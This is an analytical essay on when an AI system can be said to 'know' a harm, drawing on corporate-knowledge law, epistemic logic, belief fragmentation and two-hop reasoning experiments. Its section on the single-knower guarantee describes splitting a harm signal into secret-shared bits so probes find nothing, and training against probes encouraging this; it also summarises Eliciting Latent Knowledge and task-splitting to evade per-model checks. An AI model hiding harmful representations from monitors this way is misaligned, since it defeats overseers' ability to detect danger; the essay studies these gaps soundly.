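If knowledge is defined as truth in every situation the agent considers possible, then an agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. The agent has ruled out every situation in which either premise is false, so it has also ruled out every situation in which ψ is false, even if it has never thought about ψ.

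Logicians call such agents logically omniscient, and *Reasoning About Knowledge* concedes that nobody can hope to build such robots. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) call this notion of knowledge external and information-based. A designer ascribes knowledge to a machine from outside, without assuming that the machine has computed it or could answer a question about it. This is harmless when the designer is checking whether a communication protocol works, but in a guarantee it would make a developer responsible for conclusions that no part of the system could have reached.

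For example, in some encryption systems the secret key follows mathematically from the published key, although nobody has a practical way to work it out. Under the sum guarantee, a network that had read the published key and a textbook on arithmetic would count as knowing the secret key. A network that had read a hospital's dosing software would count as knowing about every bug in it, because a program's behavior follows from its code and the rules of its language.

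A large language model is trained on a great deal of published medicine and engineering, so the premises for most harms that an expert could foresee are probably in its weights or its input. The developer would have an excuse only if the system lacked a premise, as when a patient hides that he takes X. This standard is close to strict liability, and it would forbid many of the honest mistakes that limiting the guarantee to knowing harm was meant to allow. It would also give developers an incentive to remove pharmacology from the training data, which would make the guarantee easier to meet without making any patient safer.

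Courts that add up employees' knowledge have mostly avoided this result because they counted only particular records and notices and, in Bank of New England, also required proof of wilfulness, but the sum guarantee has neither limit.

*A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) considers a version in which knowing a claim means giving it at least a certain probability, which weakens closure a little. Suppose the threshold is 90%. A system might be 90% sure that the patient takes X, and 90% sure that if he takes X, Y will kill him, but only 80% sure that Y will kill him. It would then know both premises but not the conclusion. The problem grows with the number of premises, since ten independent premises at 95% each are all true only about 60% of the time. But the same paper proves that closure still holds for conclusions that follow by logic alone, so a threshold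 would not help with the encryption key.

A limit on effort would help more. In Perrier's scoring of corporate knowledge, the times of a procedure's steps add up and their errors compound. He was scoring searches, but the same arithmetic works for a chain of deductions. With a reference time of 10 seconds, one step that takes 2 seconds and fails 5% of the time scores 0.79, while five such steps score 0.39. The encryption key would score almost zero. The clinic's conclusion takes one easy step, so it would still count as known. But a developer who adopts such a limit has given up the pure sum and moved towards Diamantis's test, and faces the same difficulty in choosing where to set the limit.

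### How a developer could meet the single-knower guarantee by scattering information

The single-knower guarantee relies on a sense of "knowing" that is closer to the ordinary one. The network that recommended Y would not have violated it, because no component represented that Y would kill this patient. But a developer could meet this guarantee without preventing any deaths.

Suppose a network has a component that holds 1 when an action is seriously harmful and 0 when it is not, and the network sometimes takes the action anyway. The developer replaces this component with two others. One holds a random bit, and the other holds the same bit if the action is safe and the opposite bit if it is harmful. Each bit looks random on its own, as in the example of the additive, but the two differ exactly when the action is harmful. Later layers can compare the two bits wherever they previously read the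 original signal. If they do so without rebuilding that signal in one place, the network behaves exactly as before and no single component represents harm. Cryptographers use this technique, called secret sharing, to divide a password between two people so that neither can use it alone.

A developer might also cause this by accident. Training that penalised a network whenever a probe found harm in one component could favour networks that spread the same information across several.

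The two bits are probably in the same component if a component is everything in the residual stream after a given layer, but there is no natural limit on how large a component can be. If the whole network counts as one component, the single-knower guarantee becomes the sum guarantee under Halpern and Moses's definitions, because the distributed knowledge of a group of one is what its only member knows. The two guarantees would then differ only if representing a conclusion takes more than storing its premises. Very small components raise a different problem. A single number in the stream rarely represents anything by itself, so if each number counted as a component, the network would know almost nothing.

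Courts applying the one-person rule already have an agreed list of persons. A developer making a similar guarantee about a neural network would have to publish a list of its components before training, and show that training had not moved the information into combinations that the list left out.

### Which computation the organisation guarantee covers

The case for the organisation guarantee starts from Halpern and Moses's point that a processor's actions can depend only on its local information. What happens to the patient depends on the information the nurse had when she picked up the bottle. *Reasoning About Knowledge* adds that an agent who has to act on her knowledge must be able to compute it. That requirement excludes the encryption key, because no computation that selects an action could have worked it out. Focusing on action also makes scattering the bits less useful as an evasion,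 because both halves of a split signal can still reach the place where the network chooses what to do.

That place is hard to locate. A language model's last step turns the residual stream into probabilities for the next token, but a recommendation takes many tokens, and the computation that determined Y may have happened several layers or sentences earlier. A guarantee that covers only the last step ignores information that helped determine Y and was then overwritten. Counting the whole network as the selecting computation turns the guarantee back into the sum guarantee, because everything the network stores has then already reached that computation. Some systems have one model propose an action, a second approve it and an ordinary program carry it out. The developer would have to specify which of these selects the action, preferably before a failure occurs.

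"Reaches" is also ambiguous. It might mean only that the information is present in the stream where the network makes the choice, but that would count facts that no later computation can read. It might instead mean that the information affects the choice. This reading is worse, because a network that worked out that Y would kill the patient, but whose choice was unaffected by this, would not count as knowing it. The less such facts affected a network's choices, the easier the guarantee would be to meet. A better definition would count information that is present in a form the selecting computation can use. A researcher might establish this by showing that the information changes the network's choices in other cases.

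The second half of the guarantee covers information that the developer designed the system to deliver. This works well for parts that engineers build by hand. If a developer attaches a drug-interaction checker to the model and a software fault loses its warning, the system counts as knowing about the danger, much as a German court would treat a company that lost its surveyor's letter. It works less well inside the network, where training sets the weights and nobody lays out a route for each fact. If a developer said the system was designed to do whatever its training was meant to teach it, every gap in what it learned would count as knowledge. The guarantee would then punish carelessness as if it were knowledge, which Tatel objected to in the case of companies.

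*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an accident that shows how the guarantees differ. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car was in a collision that left a pedestrian trapped underneath it. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software classified the crash as a side impact and did not recognise that anyone was under the car. The car then pulled over, which was its standard manoeuvre, and dragged the pedestrian along the road.

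If the tracking data implied that a person was underneath, the car broke the sum guarantee. It kept the single-knower guarantee, because no part of it had drawn that conclusion. Whether it kept the organisation guarantee depends on the design. The computation that selected the manoeuvre received the wrong classification, so knowledge of the danger did not reach it. But engineers presumably make a car track pedestrians so that it can avoid hurting them, and on that basis the information should have reached that computation.

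### Tracing fault to the people behind the system

Mukherjee and Chang hold that an AI system cannot have a guilty mind, and they worry that its independence hides the choices of the people who built and deployed it. They propose that courts use features of the system as evidence about those people. The goal that a developer trained the system to pursue would be evidence of intent, its predictions evidence of what people could foresee, and its safeguards evidence of how much care they took.

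The article cites *Bank of New England* in support. A court can piece together what a company knew from information scattered among its departments, and the article argues that courts should similarly infer the fault of the humans responsible for a system from its training objective, risk logs and safety filters. It does not use the case to add up facts stored in different parts of a model, so it is not authority for the sum guarantee.

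They read the doctrine a little generously, as combining employees' knowledge and purpose, when most American judges have refused to combine purposes. Their argument about intent does not really need the doctrine. If a developer rewards a system for getting around copyright protection, as in one of their examples, the reward is good evidence of what the developer wanted. That is much closer to Bant's argument that a system's workings show what it is for.

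Mukherjee and Chang also argue that courts should not let developers plead ignorance of a risk that their own training data described. They leave the limits to the courts. Without strict limits, a company that trained a model on much of the public internet would be responsible for knowing nearly everything on it, including much that none of its employees had read. This is the problem of the sum guarantee again, with the developer as the knower. Their other kind of evidence, a high risk score logged by the system, is stronger. If the system had logged one for this prescription, the warning would have concerned the action itself, and someone at the company could have read it.

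### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI researchers have a closely related problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions by the system. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video would look reassuring, even though the predictor may have had to predict the theft to get the video right.

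The researchers wanted to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases where they can check the answer. In those cases, a reporter that answers from what the predictor has computed gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ when the video would fool the person, which is when the answer matters most. The researchers looked for a training method that would produce the first kind of reporter even in the worst case, and they found a possible counterexample to every method they considered.

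A solution would help with any of the three guarantees, because a developer could ask the reporter whether each proposed action was seriously harmful and block it if the answer was yes. But it would not settle what counts as knowing. The researchers concentrated on cases where the predictor clearly seems to have worked out the fact in question, and the clinic is not one of them. A sufficiently capable reporter could find "he takes X" in one part of the network and "X with Y is fatal" in another, then draw the conclusion itself that Y would kill the patient, as the wise man in the logic textbook would. Its answer would save the patient, but it would show only that the network had distributed knowledge of the danger.

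A reporter that passed on only the conclusions the network had already drawn would not flag a problem with the prescription. A developer who wants to save the patient should therefore prefer a reporter that combines facts. An investigator who wants to find out whether the network acted knowingly may need a reporter limited to the network's own conclusions, because the investigator could mistake a fact-combining reporter's reasoning for the network's.

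## Whether a network is more like a company or like one person

Each of the three guarantees treats a network's components somewhat like a company's employees. A developer could object that the components are more like parts of one person's brain, and that courts decide whether a defendant knew what he was doing without examining his individual neurons. On this view, people should judge a network as a whole, as they judge a person.

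### Whether a component can be innocent

Judges who refuse to add up employees' knowledge, as Devlin did, often call each employee's piece innocent. The word fits the receptionist and the pharmacist because either of them could have been guilty. If the receptionist had known about the interaction and hidden the form, a court could have convicted her. Under the one-person rule, a company's guilt comes from one person's guilt, so it makes sense to look for that person.

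A layer of a network multiplies and adds numbers. It makes no choices, so it cannot be guilty or innocent in the way a person can. The single-knower guarantee requires a component that represents the harm, not a guilty one. But much of the reason for insisting on a single knower came from the guilt of individual people, so it does not apply to networks.

If prosecutors had to meet the same demand for human defendants, they could not convict anyone. A poisoner's memory of his victim's prescriptions and his knowledge of pharmacology presumably depend on many brain cells. No single cell understands the plan, but prosecutors need to show only that the poisoner did.

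This argument defeats only part of the case against aggregation. Tatel's main objection in Science Applications was that pooling turns carelessness into knowledge, and that can happen with one person too. Suppose a doctor learned at medical school that taking X with Y is fatal. One morning she reads that her patient takes X, and that afternoon she prescribes Y without connecting the two facts. She has been careless, but if the danger never crossed her mind, she was not aware that Y would kill him. Treating the network as one person therefore settles whose knowledge counts, but not whether the network ever connected the relevant facts.

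### Inferring a state of mind from conduct

Diamantis (2016), in *Corporate Criminal Minds*, argued that courts should treat a company as a single agent. He calls respondeat superior and the collective knowledge doctrine "atomistic" because both derive the company's mental state from those of its employees. Employees' knowledge can be added together because everything people know is true and truths cannot conflict, but their beliefs and intentions can conflict. If a teller intends to skip a report and his supervisor intends every report to be filed, a court cannot use the collective knowledge doctrine to determine what the bank intended. Federal criminal law uses more than a hundred terms and combinations of terms for mental states, and a rule that worked for one might fail for another.

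Diamantis would instead have jurors infer a company's state of mind the way they infer a person's. Jurors cannot see into a human defendant's mind either, so they rely on what he did and the circumstances. In one Illinois case, jurors could infer that a man meant to cause a permanent disability because he had used a bottle, struck hard and given no warning. In a case against a company, each side would tell a story with the company as its main character, and the jurors would decide which state of mind best explained its conduct.

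Diamantis applies this to the Herald of Free Enterprise. Prosecutors would say that a ferry company sent a ship to sea with its bow doors open, and jurors would naturally infer gross negligence. The company could reply with evidence of repeated safety checks and strict discipline, if it had any, but an inquiry had found sloppiness from top to bottom. Diamantis attributes the company's acquittal to respondeat superior, although the English courts were applying the narrower identification doctrine. The example still shows how a company could be convicted under his approach when no single employee was guilty enough.

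Diamantis's approach could also acquit a company whose employee was guilty. A lobbyist for Sun-Diamond, a group of Californian growers, defrauded his employer to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. An appeals court upheld charges against Sun-Diamond because the lobbyist might also have meant to help the company, though the court admitted that the company looked more like a victim. Under Diamantis's approach, jurors could have inferred from the fraud that Sun-Diamond intended no bribery.

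A similar inquiry into the model that recommended Y would begin with the patient's notes, which mentioned X, and the model's record of explaining the interaction correctly. Investigators could then check whether it had warned other patients taking X. They could also repeat the event, which no court can do with a person or a company. They could delete X from the notes and run the model again, then replace X with a harmless drug, and repeat this a thousand times. If the model stopped recommending Y whenever the notes described the danger in slightly different words, it would look more like an agent that had overlooked something than one indifferent to the patient.

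Jurors' inferences about people depend on knowing how people work, which makes them hard to extend to companies and networks. In Diamantis's example, jurors conclude that a defendant heard a loud bang nearby because they know how hearing works. Companies have no ears, so Diamantis suggests letting jurors assume that a company knows any generally available information that matters to its survival. It is hard to find an equivalent assumption for a network. A language model processes every word of the notes, but this does not establish that a particular word affected the recommendation. A mistake that would suggest recklessness in a doctor may be an ordinary quirk in a model.

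Diamantis also has a reason for trusting jurors' inferences that does not apply to a developer's guarantee. He regards corporate minds as a useful legal fiction and wants courts to attribute them to companies the way the public does, because punishment expresses the public's condemnation. A developer's guarantee is supposed to prevent deaths, so it has to be based on an accurate prediction of what the network will do. An account of the network that everyone finds natural may still predict its behaviour badly.

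### How people judge a human, a company and a robot

Diamantis relies on psychological research about groups that people perceive as a unit, usually because the members share a goal. People seem to infer such a group's intentions in much the same way as they infer a person's. In one 2010 experiment, they inferred intentions at similar rates and speeds for groups and individuals.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, extended the comparison to AI. They recruited 614 people in the United States online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 513 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a short story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or an artificially intelligent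 robot that could make its own decisions. The story stated either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that Jarvis did not. It ended with either a dry season in which many people fell seriously ill or a rainy one in which nobody did.

Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis had known about the pollution and wanted it. The table shows how strongly the ratings depended on the story's statement about knowledge and on the kind of agent. The measure, partial eta squared, runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of variation a factor accounts for once variation due to the other factors is excluded.

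| Rating | Whether the story said Jarvis knew | Human, company or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.189 | 0.001, not significant |
| Blame | 0.219 | 0.038 |
| Knowledge | 0.574 | Not significant |
| Desire to pollute | 0.132 | Not significant |

Stuart and Kneer expected people to blame the human most, the company less and the robot least, but the company received about as much blame as the human. When people fell ill, the robot received less blame than either and, oddly, less than a robot whose pollution did no harm. That last difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not. One explanation is that once people have been hurt, participants look for a human who is really responsible.

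The researchers tested whether participants meant "knew" loosely when they applied it to a robot. They showed participants four statements together: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in inverted commas, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If people thought a robot only stores information, they should have preferred the weaker wordings for it, but their preferences did not differ significantly between the robot, the company and the human.

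This is decent evidence that people will treat an AI system as one knower without asking what inside it does the knowing. It is little evidence of when they would decide that a system knows something, because the story told them that it did. A test closer to the clinic case would give Jarvis one module that stores what is in the fertiliser and another that stores what pollutes groundwater, then let participants judge what Jarvis knows. Only about 43 people read each of the twelve versions, so the study could also have missed modest differences between the agents. Giving the robot a name and saying that it takes "his own decisions" also encourages people to think of it as a person. The researchers raise this problem and suggest comparing a human-like AI with one in a box.

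### When one person's knowledge is divided

The main reason to doubt that a network resembles a person is that it might give the correct answer in one setting and act as if it lacked that information in another. A person can normally use the same knowledge for many purposes. A doctor who can tell a student never to combine X and Y will usually also refuse to prescribe them together, so people who call her knowledgeable are predicting both what she will say and what she will do.

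Philosophers have noticed that people do this too. David Lewis gave himself as an example in 1982, which Egan (2021) retells in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. Lewis had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but each could guide him on a different occasion. If asked which way was north, he might point across the street when walking along it, but along the track when riding the train.

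Egan also describes a friend who was watching a film at home when a storm cut off the electricity. The friend decided to check his email instead and went upstairs to switch on the computer. He knew that computers need electricity, and could have explained this at any time, but he did not apply that knowledge to what he was doing. Models of belief that give each person a single stock of information cannot represent this, because they use the same stock to explain everything the person says and does.

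*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) suggests describing a mind with a table that lists what information is available for each purpose. For example, Jack can say where Beatrice Ogden lives when he hears her name, but cannot produce her name when he hears the apartment number. A telephone directory has the same limitation, since it contains everything needed to find a name from a number but doesn't let you do so quickly. A table like Jack's might describe the model in the clinic example.

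| What the doctor asks for | Information the model can use |
|---|---|
| A list of the patient's drugs | He takes X |
| The dangers of combining X and Y | The combination is fatal |
| A prescription for this patient | Neither fact |

Anyone who asks whether this model knew has to choose between rules much like the three guarantees. On the single-stock view, a person who believes two facts also believes what follows from them, as in the sum guarantee. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive Knowledge*, tentatively proposed that a person knows something if any one compartment of his mind knows it, which is the single-knower rule applied inside one head. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* explains that, on this proposal, a thinker knows the combination of facts within a compartment, but not across compartments. A doctor whose knowledge of the patient's drugs was in one compartment and whose pharmacology was in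 another would therefore know both facts, but would not know that Y would kill the patient. The paper argues that this forces Lewis to give up one of two essential parts of his theory of knowledge, either the claim that everyday knowledge is incompatible with familiar sceptical doubts once they become relevant, or the claim that knowing something rules out every relevant possibility in which it is false.

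Elga and Rayo reject a similar rule for belief, that a person believes whatever is available to her for at least one purpose. They imagine a witness who confidently picks bearded men out of police line-ups, but helps an artist draw a man without a beard. Under that rule she believes both that the criminal had a beard and that he did not. The rule would describe a second witness with the opposite habits in the same way, although the police should expect different things from the two. Elga and Rayo prefer to say that someone has a belief if her table, which lists what is available to her for each purpose, predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily expect from a believer.

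Some of the model's behaviour in the clinic matters more than the rest. Suppose the model also answers correctly when the doctor asks whether Y would harm this patient. Many people would then say that it knew Y would harm the patient, as with Egan's friend on the stairs. But the *Model Penal Code* requires awareness, and the friend was not aware that his plan would fail until he pressed the switch. A guarantee would therefore cover this model's prescription if it used "know" in the everyday sense, but might not if it used the word as criminal lawyers do.

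Someone can also use information without being able to report it. Elga and Rayo discuss a patient with brain damage who could not say how a slot was tilted, or hold a card at the same angle, yet turned the card correctly whenever she put it through the slot. Investigators who only asked her questions would have concluded that she lacked the information. They could make the same mistake with a network that acts on a fact but does not report it.

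These tables can be drawn up without deciding what counts as a component, because the rows stand for purposes, which Elga and Rayo say do not correspond to parts of the mind. A developer could fill in a table by testing the network's behaviour, but would have to decide how finely to divide the purposes. If every wording of a request gets its own row, the table lists everything the network does and explains nothing. A sensible measure of how much a network resembles one person is the length of the shortest table that predicts its behaviour, with a shorter table meaning a closer resemblance. The table for most doctors would need few rows about X and Y. The table for a network whose warnings depended on punctuation would need thousands, and it might not support a worst-case guarantee, because the dangerous row might be one that nobody had tested.

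In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021), the rows contain probabilities, and a rational agent chooses the action with the best expected result according to the row it is using. Suppose the model puts the chance that Y would kill the patient at 99% when someone asks about the danger, but at one in a million when someone asks for a prescription. Recommending Y could then be rational according to the second figure. That explains the recommendation, but a developer should be slow to treat it as an excuse, because the model should not have used that figure at all.

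Separate storage may also be the wrong explanation for a network's failure to combine two facts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who does not see that his move allows an easy checkmate. Schwarz finds fragmentation a promising account of such failures, but still calls it "a crude simplification". The player can see the whole board and knows the rules, so it seems more natural to say that he has not worked out a consequence than that he stores the positions of the bishop and the king separately. A network could likewise have both facts about the patient available and still fail to draw the conclusion. Researchers can distinguish these two kinds of failure only by experimenting on the network's internals.

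### When a group's view differs from its members' views

A group can also reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in a 2002 paper that Diamantis cites against adding up individual intentions. Suppose the clinic asks three doctors about the patient, and they agree that Y is dangerous to him only if he both takes X and would die from combining X with Y.

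| | Does he take X? | Is X with Y fatal? | Would Y kill him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each doctor's answers are consistent. If the clinic votes on the last question, it gives the patient Y. If it votes on the first two questions and reasons from the results, it withholds Y, although two of the three doctors think Y is safe.

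Changing the size of the majority does not help. Exactly two doctors accept each of these claims: he takes X, the combination is fatal, and Y would not kill him. Any rule that counts the doctors equally and treats every question alike must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, since that means holding that he does not take X, that the combination is safe, and that Y would kill him anyway. List and Pettit proved more generally that a group must give some members or some questions priority if it wants a complete and consistent set of answers whatever its members think.

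Adding a third question can lead the group to a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose the danger also depends on whether the dose is large enough, and each doctor answers no to a different one of the three questions. Each question still gets two yes votes, so a clinic that reasons from the votes concludes that Y would kill the patient, even though all three doctors think it would not. If the clinic recorded this conclusion and gave him Y anyway, a court that required one person to have believed in the danger would find nobody who did.

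The doctors' case concerns judgements rather than knowledge, because at least one doctor is wrong about each question. It is still a problem for anyone who tries to work out a group's view by listing its members' views, because the list contains contradictions and the clinic's conclusion depends on its procedure.

The lesson also applies to a network, with one qualification. Unlike doctors, layers do not have opinions on a shared set of questions. But several components can push the output towards Y while one pushes against it, and the outcome depends on how strong each contribution is and what later layers do with the sum. A researcher could not work out what the network concluded by counting the components on each side. This supports judging the network as a whole, as long as the judgement takes account of how the network combines its parts.

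### Systems made of several models

A system made of several models resembles a company more closely than a single network does. Suppose the clinic replaces its staff with one model that reads patients' forms, another that answers questions about pharmacology and a third that orders drugs. Each has its own input and output, and engineers can query or replace one without the others. The design lists the models, much as a payroll lists employees, so engineers do not need to argue about what counts as a component. Each model could also plausibly know things on its own, so it is reasonable to ask whether any one of them had both facts.

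The answer depends partly on whether the three models are different or are copies of the same one. Copies have identical weights, so if one has learned that X with Y is fatal, they all have. They differ only in what they have read since they started work, like clinic employees who all had the same medical training but saw different forms. The copy that read this patient's form would have both facts, so we wouldn't need to combine what different copies know to show that the facts were known together. We would only need to ask whether that one network connected them. If the three models had been trained separately, the one that read the form might know no pharmacology, and the case would be much closer to the original clinic.

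The third legal view is also easier to apply here than inside one network, where nobody lays out a route for each fact. Models in such a system usually pass each other text, which engineers can record. Suppose the form-reading model sends the ordering model a summary limited to 50 words, and X is left out to fit the limit. The record would show where the information stopped, and the developer's design documents might show who chose the limit and whether anyone had warned them about it. Elliott and the German courts look for this kind of evidence in a company.

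Dividing the work also allows the evasion that Elliott feared from managers, since a developer could make sure that no model saw both a patient's drugs and the order. A customer could do the same by splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests and sending each one to a separate copy. The customer would know the whole plan and keep it from the copies, like the client who deliberately leaves his estate agent ignorant. A guarantee that covered only what each copy knew would prevent neither arrangement.

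The discursive dilemma applies almost unchanged to systems in which several models vote on an answer. Three models could fill in the doctors' table as the doctors did, and whether the patient got Y would then depend on whether the developer had them vote on the facts or on the prescription. Stuart and Kneer have proposed repeating their experiment with groups of people, groups of AIs and mixed groups, which would at least show whom the public would blame.

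## Whether networks combine facts they store separately

A copy of a model that has read the patient's form and learned the pharmacology still has to connect the two facts before it recommends a drug. Researchers test this by teaching a network two facts and asking a question that it can answer only by combining them. Networks pass anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending mainly on how they learned the facts and whether they can write out their steps. If they nearly always passed, the developer's choice among the three guarantees would matter much less, because a network that stored the premises would usually have drawn the conclusion too.

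### Why the order of the layers matters

Most of the experiments use two-hop questions, which need two lookups. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a network has to find that John Lennon performed the song, and then that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge, because he is the answer to the first lookup and the starting point of the second. A network that answers "Yoko Ono" without first writing "Lennon" is doing latent multi-hop reasoning.

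In the original clinic case, the network has to look up only one fact in its weights, because the notes name X. Suppose instead that the notes give a brand name, and that the network learned from different texts that this brand contains X and that combining X with Y is fatal. The network then has to identify X, the bridge between the two facts, before it can recognize the danger.

A transformer runs through its layers only once for each token. If the weights of layer 20 store the fact that the brand contains X, and the weights of layer 10 store the dangers of X, the network retrieves X too late to look up its dangers, because layer 10 has already run. The pharmacist would have the same problem if a memo about the patient reached her after she had handed over the bottle.

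Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, estimate how often layer order would prevent a network from combining two facts. If each fact sits in one random layer, the first is in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. A network may also store a fact in several places. With two copies of each fact in random layers, at least one copy of the first comes before a copy of the second five times out of six. If order were the only obstacle, a network should therefore answer at least half of the two-hop questions whose parts it knows.

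### Finding the first answer too late

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for late memos in six openly available models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A model might guess "Yoko Ono" just because her name often appears near the word "Imagine", so they dropped any question that a model still got right without the song or the word "performer". For each model, they then chose a few hundred questions it answered correctly and a few hundred it got wrong despite answering each half correctly on its own. The second group resembles the clinic, because the network had both facts but failed to combine them.

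The researchers copied a model's activations at the word "Imagine" into another prompt, which led the model to describe what those activations represented. The description named the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly when the activations came from early layers. The final answer appeared at the last word of the question, usually in later layers. This suggests the models did the two lookups one after the other.

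Every model identified the bridge in at least 41% of the questions it got wrong. In the Lennon example, this means the model identified Lennon and could name his wife if asked, but still did not answer "Yoko Ono". Timing seems to be part of the reason. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at about layer 9 on average when the answer was right, and at about layer 12 when it was wrong.

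To test whether the models failed because information arrived too late, Biran and colleagues took activations from a later layer, put them back into an earlier one at the same word, and let the pass continue from there. This method, which they call back-patching, gives the later layers another chance to use the information. Depending on the model and the word patched, it produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong.

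Those figures slightly overstate how well back-patching works, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, so some successes may have been luck, and nobody yet knows how to pick the right pair in advance. But back-patching adds no facts to the network, so if it fixes even a quarter of the failures, the network already contained everything it needed to answer those questions.

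Late arrival probably does not explain all the failures. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models handle earlier hops in earlier layers. Balesni and colleagues also tried to remove the problem by training only the early layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only its middle layers on the second, so that each pair was in the right order. The model still did little better than chance at combining them.

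### Practice at combining

Small networks trained from scratch on invented facts are easier to study, because the researchers know everything in the training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about 2,000 made-up entities, each linked to others by 20 relations. For 95% of the facts, the training data also included many of the two-hop conclusions that followed from them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

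After about 14,000 training steps the network had learned its training data almost perfectly, but it got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered new combinations of the first group of facts almost perfectly. Researchers call it grokking when a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The network never learned to combine facts from the second group, even after 2 million steps.

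How the network stores facts explains both results. At first it memorised each two-hop conclusion separately. The training data in this run had 7.2 conclusions for each individual fact in the first group, so memorising took 8.2 entries per fact, counting the fact itself. A network that combines facts needs at most two entries per fact, one in the lower layers for the first lookup and one in the upper layers for the second. Training slightly favours the solution with fewer entries, and the network eventually moved to it. But training encouraged a second copy in the upper layers only for facts the network had to use as a second step. The facts in the other group therefore stayed in the lower layers, where the second lookup could not use them.

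When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio to 18 conclusions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the amount of data at a fixed ratio did not have this effect. How often a network has to combine facts in training seems to matter more than the amount of training data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with a network of the same size and found that the second of the two facts was the one that needed the practice. The network could start from a fact it had never combined with anything, as long as it had practised using the other fact as a second step. Without that practice, its accuracy stayed near chance. A medical model that had often practised reasoning from a drug to its dangers could therefore probably do so from a brand name it had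 just learned. A model that had only read that X with Y is fatal might recite the warning when asked but still not use it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the layers divide the work. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up facts, which a two-hop question requires them to do. The researchers found two ways to fix this. One was to train the upper layers further on single facts, fed in as activations instead of words. This substantially improved performance on the combinations that had failed, although the extra training included no two-hop examples. The other was to make the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and run the input through twice, so that the same weights did both lookups. That network could combine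 all the kinds of facts they tested.

A developer whose ordinary transformer fails to combine two facts therefore could not claim the failure was unavoidable. Diamantis would ask how much effort the alternative takes, and nobody has shown that it would take little effort in a model thousands of times larger.

A network can reach some conclusions by looking up two facts at the same time instead of one after the other. Wang and colleagues also trained a network to compare two entities, for example by age. It retrieved both ages at once in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers. After long training, this worked even for facts it had never compared. If X and Y were dangerous together because each slows the heart, a network could look up both effects at once and then compare them. A network may therefore detect a side effect shared by two drugs more easily than an ingredient hidden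 by a brand name.

### Facts learned apart and facts learned together

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the same failures occur in full-sized language models. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on questions that required combining the two facts, with and without written steps. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts, then asked them questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

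The models had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the new questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the models where the researchers could measure it, the correct city was about as probable as an answer to a different question.

The result changed when the researchers varied how Llama 3 8B got the facts.

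| Where the two facts came from | Answering without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt among ten other chains | Above chance |
| One invented, one real and learned in the model's original training | About 20% correct |

The last row gives the clearest evidence of latent combination. The researchers taught the model, for instance, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No training document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so combining them perfectly would have given about 64% accuracy, and the model reached roughly a third of that.

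The second row is harder to interpret. If a document contains both "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", training can link Russ directly to Showing, so the model need not go through Hay. The facts would then have been combined in the document, as they would be at the clinic if somebody had stapled the patient's form to the drug warning.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge plays two different roles. Hay is the output when the model learns who Russ married, and the person to look up when it learns where Hay was born. The internal pattern for one role may not work for the other. This fits Zhang and colleagues' later account of the upper layers fairly well, but it does not explain why one real fact is enough to help, a result that Balesni and colleagues say they find surprising.

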